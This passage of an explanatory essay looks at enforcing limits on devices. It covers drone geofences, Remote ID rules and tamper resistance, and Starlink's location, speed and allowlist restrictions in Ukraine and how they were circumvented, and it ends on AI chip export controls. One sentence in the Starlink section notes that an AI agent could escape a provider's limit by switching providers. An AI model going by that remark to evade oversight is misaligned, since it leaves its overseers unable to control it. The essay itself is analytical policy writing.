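A geofence inside an autopilot is fairly easy to test. On the bench, an engineer feeds the autopilot simulated positions and checks that it detects each zone, including awkward cases such as notched or overlapping zones. In the field, the engineer loads a dummy zone over empty ground, flies the drone at it at top speed with a tailwind, and measures where the drone stops. These flights should also cover a lost signal and an expired map. They are worth repeating after every firmware update, because an update can change the braking as well as the geofence.

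A system that warns the pilot about a boundary needs different tests from one that stops the drone from crossing it. CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), a European standard for geo-awareness, sets minimum performance for detecting a possible breach and alerting the pilot. It also covers how an optional geofence should interact with the flight controls. Meeting the warning requirements does not show that a drone will stay out of a site.

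An independent unit must also work when the autopilot malfunctions, so the tester makes the autopilot fly through the boundary and checks that the unit intervenes. Langley's engineers connected the real hardware to a simulated flight, ran many randomly varied flights on a computer and flew the unit on several aircraft. They also verified and validated its software to Class B of NASA's standards for spacecraft systems. In a later campaign, they used it to shut down two multirotors, a Tarot X6 and a DJI S1000. NASA acknowledged in an article that cutting the power is "a bit risky to test".

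Test flights alone can't establish very low failure rates. If 100 flights pass without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the unit fails in fewer than about 3 flights in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, and few manufacturers will drop 3,000 drones in tests. This is the practical reason for making the unit small enough to check by mathematical proof. Tech Briefs describes Safeguard's detection of possible boundary violations as formally verified, which means that a proof covers every case within its assumptions. The proof does not cover faults such as a wrong map or a corroded connector.

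Tech Briefs' promotional text also claims that Safeguard "substantially outperforms embedded geo-fences". This is plausible when the autopilot fails, because Safeguard is independent of it. The broader claim needs a side-by-side trial using the same aircraft, zones and faults.

### Old maps and false positions

A drone with an old map may fly into a zone that opened last week or stay out of one that has closed. The more often zones change, the more errors an old map causes. The US proposal discussed below could bring more than 9,000 applications for new zones over five years, or about 150 a month. If the authorities approved them all at a steady rate, a three-month-old map would be missing about 450 zones. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) reports that seasonal sites such as amusement parks could have zones that are active for up to 290 consecutive days a year, so a drone would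 need each zone's dates and a correct clock as well as the zone's outline.

The rules for a zone can change while its boundary stays the same. Dutch rules adopted in September 2026 remove the need for air traffic control clearance across much of the port of Rotterdam from 26 November, according to PortNews' *Drones no longer need air traffic control clearance across much of Rotterdam* (2026). Authorised commercial operators will instead register their flights with the port, which can confirm them shortly before take-off. The ban on drones in the open category, which includes most hobby flights, stays in force. A map that marks the port only as open or closed would therefore either let in hobbyists or ground operators who have permission. To apply the rules correctly, the drone needs data on who is flying it and what the port has confirmed that day.

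Temporary restrictions are harder still. If the police close the airspace over a burning warehouse at 14:00, a drone that took off nearby at 13:50 with a map downloaded that morning has no information about the closure unless the pilot's app is online and passes it on. Safeguard in its published form can't help, because it takes no input from a radio link during flight. This protects it from interference over the link but also keeps out legitimate updates. A designer who wants both protection and late updates has to add a channel for authenticated updates, which can itself fail or be attacked. Starlink avoids the onboard map by applying geographic limits in its satellite network, but this only affects devices that need the network.

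A drone with an out-of-date map should at least show the map's age. Blocking flight once the map passes a certain age gives stronger protection, but it can leave a rescue team without a usable drone in a valley with no mobile signal. The block is probably worth the inconvenience for a camera drone near an airport, but a prominent warning and a phone call to the air traffic authority make more sense for the rescue team.

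The satellite signals a drone uses to find its position can be jammed or spoofed. Jamming drowns out the signals, so the receiver loses its fix, but the drone can at least detect the loss. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver reports a false position as if it were valid. A geofence that relies on that position may then let the drone into a restricted zone or stop it kilometres away from one. Autonomy Global's *Securing the Skies* notes that the updated SORA guidance considers both kinds of attack.

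The main defence against false satellite signals is to compare the satellite position with a source that doesn't use those signals, such as the accelerometers, a camera or a different radio system. A sudden jump of 300 metres is easy to detect because no small drone can move that fast, but a false position that drifts slowly from the true one is much harder to detect. A second GPS receiver protects against a broken receiver but adds little against false signals, since both receivers pick up the same ones. This is the strongest reason for Safeguard's other position source, and a buyer should ask what a supposedly independent unit uses to find its position.

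### What regulators require now

The EU has begun to consider going further than geo-awareness. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), published on 11 February after a series of drone incidents, promises faster work with member states on defining zones and publishing them digitally. Building on that work, the Commission, EASA and the member states are to assess the technical conditions for future geofencing. Separately, the plan's measures to simplify regulation include a possible extension of geo-awareness to all drones above 100 grams. None of these measures requires anyone to install geofencing yet. The Straits Times' *EU eyes tighter registration, no-fly zones to tackle drone threats* (2026), an AFP report, describes software that blocks flights in mapped zones as the eventual intention.

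The order of work is sensible, because a geofence that enforces a bad map stops the wrong flights. The plan also describes a modest role for geofencing, which could prevent compliant drones from entering sensitive areas unintentionally. Officials told AFP that tighter controls would not stop people intent on causing problems, but would help the authorities identify legitimate flights quickly.

EASA has since begun to turn the plan into legal text. A draft discussed with industry in June 2026 would clarify the national conditions and geographic zones for drones. DroneXL (2026) reports that the first changes could take effect from mid-2028, but the whole framework would not be fully in operation before 2031. EASA published its proposals on 18 September. According to *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026), an article on the French site Helicomicro, they would let manufacturers of class C0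 drones replace the fixed 120-metre ceiling with a limiter that the pilot can set to another value. Class C4 drones, which now need no limiter, would need either a fixed or an adjustable one. The proposals allow a tolerance of 15 metres, so a drone with a 120-metre limit could reach 135 metres and still comply.

Britain is extending geo-awareness through its own product rules. The *Explanatory Note* to amendments made in 2025 lists additional geo-awareness requirements for classes UK0 to UK4, which include the lightest drones.

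The United States is creating more zones without requiring drones to enforce them. In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a procedure for operators of certain fixed sites, such as power stations, chemical plants and state prisons, to apply for an unmanned aircraft flight restriction. Congress first ordered such a procedure in 2016. A standard zone would typically reach up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) and stay within the site's property boundary (National Law Review, 2026). Designations would last up to five years and could be renewed. Special zones, with stricter access, would protect sites that face a credible security threat.

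Under the FAA's proposal *Designation-Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), a zone would be a legal designation that tells pilots to stay out and lets the authorities penalise those who don't. The proposal states that a zone would not create a physical boundary or authorise the site to set up a geofence. According to its executive summary, operators who want to cross a standard zone must broadcast Remote ID, notify the site and take no longer than necessary. The summary includes no requirement that the drone itself block entry. The FAA expects the main benefit to come from compliant operators avoiding the area.

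AVweb's *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency extended the comment period, which ended on 5 August 2026. If the rule takes effect as proposed, a power station that obtains a zone will have a stronger legal claim against an intruder, but no assurance that the drone will stop. DJI turned its American no-fly zones into warnings in 2025, so even a drone with a current map may only alert its pilot. The property-line rule also lets a drone fly right up to the fence. If its geofence starts braking there at 15 metres per second, the drone will stop about 43 metres inside, or up to 48 metres with the position error. A manufacturer that wants to keep its drones out has to start braking them over the neighbours' land, where they are still allowed to fly.

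## Requiring a drone to identify itself

The FAA compares Remote ID to a number plate because it lets other people find out who a drone belongs to. Under the FAA's proposal, pilots would have to broadcast it to cross a standard zone, but it doesn't itself keep drones out.

Pilots in the United States have had to use Remote ID since 16 September 2023, with some exceptions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a drone with a built-in transmitter must broadcast its serial number or a session ID that stands in for it. It must also broadcast its position, altitude and velocity, the control station's position and altitude, the time, and whether the drone is in an emergency. It must send all of this at least once a second. Both reported positions must be within 100 feet (30 metres) of the true ones 95 per cent of the time.

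The message goes out over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a compatible phone can read it. A passer-by can see where the pilot is standing but can't look up the pilot's name. According to DIN Media, a German publisher of standards, the technical standard for these messages is meant to remove pilots' anonymity while preserving their "operational privacy". That privacy is fairly limited, because a neighbour who is annoyed by a drone can find and confront the pilot without knowing their name.

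The FAA originally wanted drones to report over the internet as well. It dropped that requirement in its *RemoteID Final Rule* (2021), reasoning that broadcasting is cheaper and simpler, works without an internet connection and is less vulnerable to a widespread failure. But a broadcast leaves no record unless a receiver is within range.

### From a broadcast to a name

Suppose an officer sees a drone hovering over a prison yard. The officer uses a Remote ID app on a phone to get the drone's number and the position of its control station. The fastest way to find the pilot is to go to that position. If the pilot has already left, the officer still has the number.

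Only the FAA can match a serial number or session ID to its registry, and it can share the result with authorised police and security staff. The match is possible because eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement* requires a drone's registration to include its serial number before it can fly. Until recently, police had to ask the FAA for each match. The agency has since built a tool called DiSCVR. It lets authorised agencies check whether a drone is registered and whether its operator has the waivers needed for certain flights, according to Police1's *FAA expands drone oversight and operational access for public safety agencies*.

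The registry lists the person who registered the drone, but that person may have lent or sold it, so the officer still has to establish who was flying. AVweb's *FAA Tightens Drone Enforcement* reports a maximum penalty of $75,000 per violation, although the fines the FAA assessed between 2023 and 2025 ranged from under $2,000 to just over $36,000.

All of this happens after the drone has flown over the prison. Requiring identification makes the user traceable but doesn't stop the act, as an operating limit would. Like the law against flying too high, it mainly influences people who expect to get caught. The same is true of requiring an AI agent to work under a named account, which shows who is responsible for an action but doesn't prevent it. Remote ID data from Indianapolis includes the track of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower. That data could help an investigator, but it didn't prevent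 the collision.

### The take-off ban in Part 89

Part 89 contains one operating limit. Before take-off, a drone with a built-in transmitter must automatically test its Remote ID equipment and show the pilot the result. The drone's software must prevent the pilot from taking off if the equipment doesn't work or isn't broadcasting the required message.

During flight, the drone must monitor its identification equipment and alert the pilot if it fails, but Part 89 doesn't require the drone to land automatically. Instead, the pilot must land it "as soon as practicable". This is reasonable because an automatic landing could put the drone down on a road or in a lake. However, if the pilot ignores the alert, the drone can keep flying without broadcasting anything until its battery runs low.

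The take-off ban protects against broken transmitters and against pilots who would otherwise switch them off, but it doesn't cover registration. If the owner never registered the drone, it will still pass its self-test, take off normally and broadcast a serial number that an officer can't match to a name.

Part 89 includes a tamper-resistance clause because somebody who can disable the transmitter without the self-test detecting it can get around the ban. Manufacturers must design and produce the drone "in a way that reduces the ability of a person to tamper" with its Remote ID functions. The clause sets no numerical standard and doesn't specify how skilled or well equipped that person might be. Performance Level d, by contrast, sets a maximum failure rate for robot makers, but only for accidental failures.

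### Why hiding the settings was not enough

A manufacturer shows that it complies with Part 89 by following a technical method the FAA has accepted and then filing a declaration. The standards body ASTM wrote one such method, F3586-22, which covers Bluetooth and Wi-Fi broadcasting, self-tests and tamper resistance. One provision required manufacturers to mask certain items from user input so that the owner could not edit them in the ordinary way.

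The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (11 August 2022) found that this provision did not adequately ensure compliance with the tamper-resistance clause. The notice gives little further explanation, but the problem is fairly clear. The clause covers what a person is able to do to the drone, whether through a menu or by other means. Masking removes a setting from the menu but does not necessarily protect the stored value from someone who reaches it with other software, and it does nothing to protect the transmitter.

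The FAA accepted the standard with three additions:

- The system must protect the required message from being altered or disabled by any person.
- It must use techniques that make it harder for any person to modify or disable, physically or functionally, any part that affects compliance.
- The manufacturer must determine whether masking gives enough protection in its own product and, if not, add further measures.

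"Any person" includes the drone's owner, so the requirement also addresses determined operators, whereas the masking provision was mostly suited to careless ones. The word "physically" extends the requirement to the drone's parts as well as its software.

The last addition is weak because the manufacturer assesses its own product and declares it compliant. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA by a group of universities, reports no known formal assessment or audit of how well Remote ID performs. In 2023, security researchers reported that they could alter the identification data on some DJI models, and DJI fixed the flaws before the researchers published their findings. The later section on tampering covers techniques for making such changes harder.

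### Built-in transmitters and add-on modules

The owner of an older drone can comply by attaching a broadcast module, a small transmitter with its own serial number. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the module to test and monitor itself and resist tampering, much like a built-in transmitter. However, the Code has no take-off ban for drones with modules, and a module that isn't connected to the motors couldn't enforce one.

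| | Built-in transmitter | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identity in the message | Serial number of the drone, or a session ID | Serial number of the module |
| Location of the pilot | Current position of the control station | Take-off point |
| Emergency status | Included | Not required |
| Equipment fails the test before take-off | The drone can't take off | The pilot must not take off |
| Broadcast stops during the flight | The pilot gets an alert and must land | The pilot gets an alert and must land |
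| Keeping the drone in sight | Not a condition of Part 89 | Required throughout the flight |

The same rule therefore acts as an operating limit on a drone with a built-in transmitter, but only as an instruction to the pilot of a drone with an add-on module. A pilot who forgets to charge a battery-powered module can take off with a drone that isn't identifying itself, which a built-in transmitter prevents.

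The module's message is also less useful to an officer. If the pilot takes off from a car park and then walks 300 metres for a better view, the message still gives the location of the car park. Keeping the drone in sight limits how far the pilot is likely to be from it, which helps the officer a little. An owner can also move one module between several drones, so its serial number can be traced to the registered owner but not to a particular model.

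A drone can fly without a transmitter only in an FAA-recognised identification area, such as a model-aircraft field. Schools, universities and recognised community organisations can apply for one. Both drone and pilot must stay within its boundaries, and the pilot must keep the drone in sight. The location then serves as a clue to who is flying, in place of the broadcast.

FAA figures from April 2025, quoted by ASSURE, give some idea of how many drone owners had Remote ID equipment. Half of the 415,095 registrations under the main commercial rules listed it, as did 31 per cent of the 456,169 recreational registrations. Built-in transmitters made up 81 per cent of the commercial equipment and 76 per cent of the recreational equipment. A drone registered without Remote ID isn't necessarily being flown illegally, since it may be unused or flown only at a recognised field.

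### What seven receivers picked up

Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida led the ASSURE study, which used Remote ID to measure how people fly drones. From November 2023 to November 2024, the team collected messages from seven receivers at five sites in Indianapolis, Fishers, Columbus and Terre Haute, Indiana, and Daytona Beach, Florida. It identified 1,488 drones and 5,171 flights. Remote ID doesn't mark where one flight ends and the next begins, so the researchers counted a new flight when at least 20 minutes separated two detections of the same drone.

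Four of the five sites are in one state, though Embry-Riddle describes the study as nationwide. The researchers chose sites partly for convenience, because they couldn't get access to the large airports they most wanted to cover. They warn against generalising from the results. The FAA didn't start enforcing the rule until 16 March 2024, so the study's first four months may differ from the rest.

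The altitude analysis uses a larger count of 6,037 flights. Of these, 573 peaked between 400 and 500 feet and 781 reached 500 feet or more, together making up 22 per cent. The general legal ceiling is 400 feet, but some of the pilots may have had permission to fly higher, which the messages don't show. The rule also allows an error of up to 150 feet in the reported altitude, so many of the flights in the lower group could have been legal. The 781 higher flights are harder to explain this way. The researchers think most were recreational, because drones built for commercial work appeared less often at those heights.

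In the same data, DJI's software seems to have stopped pilots who were broadcasting their identity while flying at about four times the legal height. DJI made about 86 per cent of the drones in the study's breakdown by manufacturer, and its default maximum height is 500 metres, or 1,640 feet. The number of flights peaking in each 50-foot band fell to about ten as the height approached that limit, but 51 flights peaked between 1,600 and 1,650 feet, and only one went higher. Another 1,441 flights peaked between 350 and 400 feet, twice as many as in the band below, so many pilots do stop at the legal ceiling. The data can't distinguish those who obeyed the law from those whose drones had a lower limit set.

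Two-thirds of the messages came from within 1 mile of a receiver, and more than 99.5 per cent from within 10 miles. If drones were spread evenly and the receivers worked equally well at every distance, only 1 per cent of the messages from within 10 miles would come from within 1 mile, because the smaller circle has 1 per cent of the area. Reception probably weakens quickly with distance, although people may also have flown more often near the receivers. The team did not test this by flying a known drone at known distances. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the receivers, estimates a range of about 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) in towns and suburbs and 7 nautical miles (13 kilometres) in rural areas.

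Short flights make it difficult for police to act on even a good signal. Of the 4,351 flights with usable times, 38 per cent lasted less than 5 minutes, though the receivers may have missed the start or end of some. A patrol car averaging 50 km/h needs nearly 7 minutes to cover 5.6 kilometres. An officer already nearby has a much better chance of finding the pilot, because in half the flights the drone never went more than about 190 metres from the pilot.

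The receivers detected only drones broadcasting in the standard format. Pilots whose drones had no transmitter, or a broken one, don't appear in the data, so the study can't show what share of pilots ignored the rule. The 22 per cent figure for altitude can't be applied to them either, because people who skip identification may also be less careful about height. To estimate their number, researchers would need a second kind of sensor at the same site, such as a radar, and would have to count the drones it detected that sent no message. Even that count would be incomplete, because radar can miss small, slow, low-flying objects.

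### Police use since 2024

*Drones* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, found that the state, local and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation, a more basic problem than radio range. The Remote ID rule, which was meant partly to help police, had been in force for almost nine months when the report came out. The FAA had few resources to help these forces, and there was no plan or timetable for releasing either its registry interface or a police app intended by the Department of Homeland Security.

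GAO made four recommendations and has closed two of them. It closed the recommendation on the registry interface after the FAA showed in January 2026 that it had built the interface, called DiSCVR. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it, but the Department of Justice chose not to take part and has no direct access. GAO closed the recommendation on helping the police after the FAA documented a briefing and demonstration at a conference in Virginia in March 2026. One conference session is a modest step when thousands of police forces lack knowledge, and it doesn't show how many officers can now trace a drone.

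The recommendation on the Homeland Security app was still open in GAO's latest update. The department had expected to finish the work by 31 August 2025. GAO asked the department for a status report in January 2026 and was waiting for a reply.

GAO also wanted the FAA to find a way to provide live drone data over a network. Commercial operators had told GAO that local broadcasts were not enough for advanced uses such as traffic management. The FAA had expected companies to develop network identification alongside the broadcasts, but industry representatives reported little willingness to do so, partly because the signals could interfere with each other. In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that its forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would address this. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under federal review in early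 December.

Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule On State And Local Counter-Drone* describes a federal rule that expands police powers from 1 July 2026. State and local officers can qualify online to detect, identify and track drones and to warn their operators, but they need separate in-person training to disable or seize a drone. When a drone broadcasts nothing, counter-drone equipment and training may be more useful to police than access to the registry.

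### Identification in Europe and China

In its action plan of February 2026, the European Commission promised to propose registration and identification requirements for all drones above 100 grams. This would extend the EU's identification rules to drones in the lightest class, such as the 249-gram DJI Mini 4 Pro, the model that the American receivers picked up most often. The EU had more than two million registered drone operators at the end of 2024, about 20 per cent more than a year earlier.

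The Commission also wants to strengthen the link between registering as an operator and being able to use a drone, so that people can't fly unidentifiable drones. Depending on how the law implements this, it could turn registration from a duty into an operating limit. For example, a drone might not start until its owner entered a valid registration number. That would close the gap in the American take-off ban, but it would also ground a properly registered owner whenever the check failed by mistake.

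An American drone needs only a working transmitter to take off. In mainland China, a new drone also needs a registered owner, under a mandatory standard on real-name registration and activation. A second mandatory standard covers how drones identify themselves in flight. Both standards took effect on the same day in May 2026.

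## Enforcing a limit through a network the device needs

New firmware may bypass China's activation rule for drones, but a limit enforced through a service is much harder to bypass when the device needs that service for its main function. The owner of a satellite internet terminal can mount it on anything, open the case and perhaps alter the software, but the terminal is useless until the company's satellites accept its signal. The company controls which terminals it serves, and where, through its own computers, which the owner can't access.

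SpaceX's satellite internet network, Starlink, has worked this way in Ukraine, where both armies have used it to control drones. SpaceX has limited the service there by location, speed and registration. These limits affect only the connection, so a drone that loses it may crash, circle or continue along a stored route, depending on how its maker programmed it.

### Areas without service

SpaceX can limit where Starlink terminals work by refusing to serve them in a given area. In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with remote-controlled boats full of explosives, and asked SpaceX to activate Starlink there. Musk refused. Hindustan Times' *Is US limiting Starlink in Ukraine?* quotes him as saying that SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched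 off existing coverage. According to National Herald's *Elon Musk accuses Ukraine of breaching Starlink rules as dispute deepens*, Isaacson later corrected this, because coverage there had never been on. The difference matters because an operator can check for an existing boundary before a mission, but can't plan for one that appears partway through.

Reuters reported in 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk ordered Starlink coverage shut off in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX disputed the report without specifying which details were wrong. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks.

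Ukrainian forces have no Starlink service over Russia either. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry asked for American approval and more than $1 billion to get service there.

### Terminals on Russian drones

Starlink has never been officially sold in Russia. But The Insider's *No connection* reports that by 2024, Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals that intermediaries had bought abroad and activated in the names of people in third countries. A geographic boundary couldn't shut them out because Ukrainian and Russian positions are often intermingled near the front, so any area with service for one army has service for the other.

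At the end of 2025, Russian forces began mounting Starlink terminals, previously used in trenches, on drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes two of these drones. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of 30 kilometres. With Starlink, its pilots could hit vehicles on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front. The larger BM-35 first flew with a terminal on 15 January 2026 and reached Kyiv by 26 January. The pilots had live video throughout the flight, and Ukrainian jammers had little effect on the link.

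On 27 January drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. The Insider calls the attack the formal pretext for Ukraine's campaign against Russian forces' Starlink terminals, but it isn't certain that the drones used Starlink. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, thought the pilots had probably used a mesh network, in which drones relay the signal to one another, and only possibly Starlink.

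### The speed limit and the allowlist

Ukraine asked SpaceX for help, and by 31 January terminals in the country were losing their connection when they moved too fast. Neither side officially disclosed the details. The Record's *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones* cites a preliminary limit of about 75 km/h, The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* gives 75 to 90 km/h, and The Insider gives 90 km/h.

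SpaceX used speed as a proxy for whether a terminal was on an attack drone. A BM-35 flies at 150 to 200 km/h, according to a Russian military blogger cited by the Institute for the Study of War, so it loses the link in normal flight. If it could stay in the air at 75 km/h, it would need 80 minutes to cover 100 kilometres instead of 30 to 40. But the same blogger put other Russian reconnaissance drones at 40 to 60 km/h, which is below the threshold, and a Ukrainian ambulance on a main road can exceed it. The speed limit also did not affect terminals in Russian command posts, which don't move.

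The second measure was an allowlist, which let only listed terminals connect. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced it on 2 February, and the first batch of listed terminals was working by 5 February. The authorities couldn't compile the list from sales records alone. The Insider estimates that Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, only half of them supplied through official channels, while officials quoted by The Record spoke of more than 50,000.

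Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones* told owners to collect the terminal's kit number, its device identifier and, if they had one, their account number. The next step depended on who they were:

- A civilian took an identity document and a taxpayer number to a local administrative service centre. Anyone with more than one terminal had to bring them all.
- A company applied online through Diia, the state services portal, from 3 February.
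- In a military unit, the communications officer entered the details in DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, without having to disclose the account. Soldiers who owned a terminal were to use an app called Army+, which didn't yet have the function.

The ministry's instructions said that authorised terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly, but also that verified users could use Starlink "without restrictions". Military users needed an exemption from the speed limit because Ukraine also flies drones that use Starlink. Kirill Lyukov of the Serhiy Prytula Charitable Foundation told Militarnyi that special accounts lifted the limit for military users (*Restrictions on Starlink*, 2026).

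The allowlist had errors at first. SpaceX and the ministry updated it only once a day, and a Ukrainian soldier told Politico that some of his own army's unregistered terminals had stopped working. An allowlist can cut off friendly users who forget to register, while a list of banned devices leaves unknown enemy terminals connected. Ukraine accepted the first kind of error, which its troops could correct by registering.

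### What changed at the front

Almost everyone who described the effects had a reason to exaggerate or play them down. Ukrainian officials wanted to show that the measure worked and to keep SpaceX cooperative. Beskrestnov called the result a disaster for the Russians, and a government communications centre reported that Russian assaults had stopped. Russian officials had reason to play down the effects, and a deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said the cut-off had not affected the work of his drone troops.

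Pro-war Russian commentators are more useful witnesses, because they were admitting damage to their own side. One of them, Alexander Sladkov, wrote that control over parts of the front had returned to its 2022 level. But they too had interests at stake, since many were raising money for replacement equipment or had long-standing quarrels with the ministry.

Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day of the following week. The average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusual, the following week was fairly ordinary, and the drop doesn't show that Russian attacks collapsed. Ukrainian troops also retook ground in the south in February, with estimates ranging from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres. The Insider notes that Ukraine had moved large forces into the area, which could explain part of the advance.

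The evidence is better for long-range drones. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had been publishing videos of strikes deep behind the front, published none after the start of February, according to The Insider. The Institute for the Study of War, which favours more military investment in Ukraine, makes the weaker claim that Rubikon kept posting strikes but stopped giving detailed locations. Both accounts are consistent with a loss of range. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, expected the army as a whole to face "inconvenience and inefficiency" but no collapse of command, because Russian troops still had radios and cables. Her judgement is probably the soundest of the group.

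### Registering through other people

An allowlist moves the weak point from the terminal to the registration process. Russian forces began paying residents of Ukraine, known as "drops", to register terminals in their own names. Ukraine's headquarters for prisoners of war said that people in Russia were also blackmailing prisoners' families into registering terminals. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. That figure is unconfirmed and, even if correct, is small compared with the number of terminals that Russian troops were trying to reconnect.

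A Ukrainian hacker group, the 256 Cyber Assault Division, exploited the demand by offering fake registration through Telegram bots. It said it had collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals, almost $6,000 in fees, and the names of 31 Ukrainians willing to act as drops. The Defence Ministry confirmed the operation. After that, any Russian soldier who tried to buy a registration had to consider that the seller might pass his position to Ukrainian artillery. This risk may have deterred more people than the identity check.

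Ruslan Leviev, founder of the Conflict Intelligence Team, told Kolomychenko that another possible route is to change a terminal's serial number to one on the list. This would get past a check that relies on the number alone, but the network could still look for the same number connecting from two places at once.

### The cap on Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine's exemption failed on the night of 13–14 October 2026. Without warning, drones on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, started losing their links above about 160 km/h. *Starlink* (2026), a Greek article in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος based on Ukrainian reporting, quotes a soldier who first blamed the weather. His unit warned others, but some lost drones worth millions of dollars.

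Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the threshold fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later. Those lower speeds are close to the ordinary limit from February, so some accounts may have temporarily lost their exemption. On 24 October the Defence Ministry announced stable connections above 400 km/h. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 12 November that the cap was back. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* cites two military sources who told the Kyiv Independent that by late November the cap applied only over Russian-occupied territory.

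A drone pilot loses the picture in both a deliberate cut-off and a breakdown, so the two look the same. Starlink had technical outages in the summer of 2025 that also disrupted Ukrainian operations, and Lyukov did not at first rule out a software glitch in October. Several observations suggested a deliberate setting. Ordinary Starlink was still working when the soldier's first Starshield terminal failed, and the cut-off came at a round number, 100 miles per hour. According to Сега's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна*, a Bulgarian news report, Zelensky also said that specialists had tested terminals at 180 km/h in the European Union and kept the connection. If so, the terminals could work at that speed and the threshold depended on location. An operator who suspects a hidden limit can test for one by changing the speed, location and account type one at a time.

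The cap mainly affected strike drones with ranges of 50 to 200 kilometres, which fly at about twice the permitted speed, and the interceptors Ukraine uses against Russia's jet-powered attack drones. It barely affected stationary terminals or short-range drones on ordinary radio. The Russian jet-powered drones fly at roughly 330 to 600 km/h, so an interceptor limited to 161 km/h falls behind even the slowest of them by nearly 3 kilometres every minute. The Ukrainian military told Axios that the share of failed missions rose from 10 to 50 to 100 per cent over three days in November. UA.News' *The failure rate of Ukrainian Armed Forces combat missions* repeats the claim without giving the number of missions. An increase is believable, but the military wanted the cap lifted and so had good reason to present the worst days.

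Nobody has accepted responsibility. Musk said that the US government owns Starshield and decides how it is used. UA.News' *Zelenskyy says Starshield network restrictions remain in place in occupied territories* notes that Reuters traced the order to the White House, while the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order. President Donald Trump denied ordering it, and SpaceX told Axios that it had restricted nothing. Two US senators asked on 13 November for the relevant records to be kept.

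Musk said that SpaceX had closed a "loophole" through which Ukraine used commercial Starlink for attacks, in breach of its terms. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, quotes the terms, which describe the service as "not designed or intended" for offensive or defensive weaponry. That reads more like a disclaimer than a ban, and it doesn't support Musk's distinction between attack and defence. Ukrainian officials dispute the breach, and Musk published no evidence of one.

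### When a network limit works

A limit enforced through a network works only if the device needs that network. Russian pilots needed Starlink to chase a moving lorry 80 kilometres away by live video, and the block largely ended that. They could still send a drone to a power station without Starlink, because the station's coordinates never change. Closer to the front, they used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and dropped more glide bombs from aircraft, neither of which relies on Starlink. Similarly, an AI agent can escape a limit set by one provider if it can switch to another.

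The service also has to tell permitted devices from forbidden ones, and each of SpaceX's tests does this imperfectly:

| What the network checks | Whom it wrongly cuts off | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Ukrainian units that advance past the boundary | Russian terminals on the Ukrainian side of it |
| Speed | Fast vehicles and Ukrainian drones without an exemption | Slow drones and fixed command posts |
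| Registration | Ukrainian users who haven't registered yet | Terminals registered through a paid or blackmailed resident |

Registration worked best because Ukraine knew most of its users and could check them in person or through the army. It would work far worse for a company whose customers sign up online with only a payment card.

Whoever relies on such a limit also depends on the company that applies it. Ukraine used this control to disconnect the Russian army within a week, and somebody in the United States used it to slow Ukraine's drones overnight. Replacing the service is slow. The drone maker Fire Point has a partial substitute, but its director, Iryna Terekh, estimates that it has 15 to 20 per cent of Starshield's capability, according to Delo.ua's *Выйти из орбиты Маска*. An Israeli system, HiSky, covers European Russia but can't carry good live video. Telegraf's *Starshield снова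 ограничили* reports that Ukraine's planned network, OBRIA, would need at least 100 satellites for continuous coverage. A SpaceX rocket carried its first test satellite into orbit on 1 October 2026.

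## Checking from a distance where an AI chip is

An AI chip is a powerful processor, usually a GPU, and data centres use thousands of them together to train and run AI models. Unlike a Starlink terminal, an AI chip doesn't need its maker's network and works just as well in a building with no internet connection. The United States requires a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China, but nothing in the chips stops a buyer in Malaysia from shipping them there.

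El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers containing GPUs worth more than $300 million to China, using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route. A shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

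The exporter and the regulator therefore have to check a limit on a device that somebody else holds. A manufacturer has the same problem when it wants to know whether a robot in a customer's factory still runs the approved firmware.

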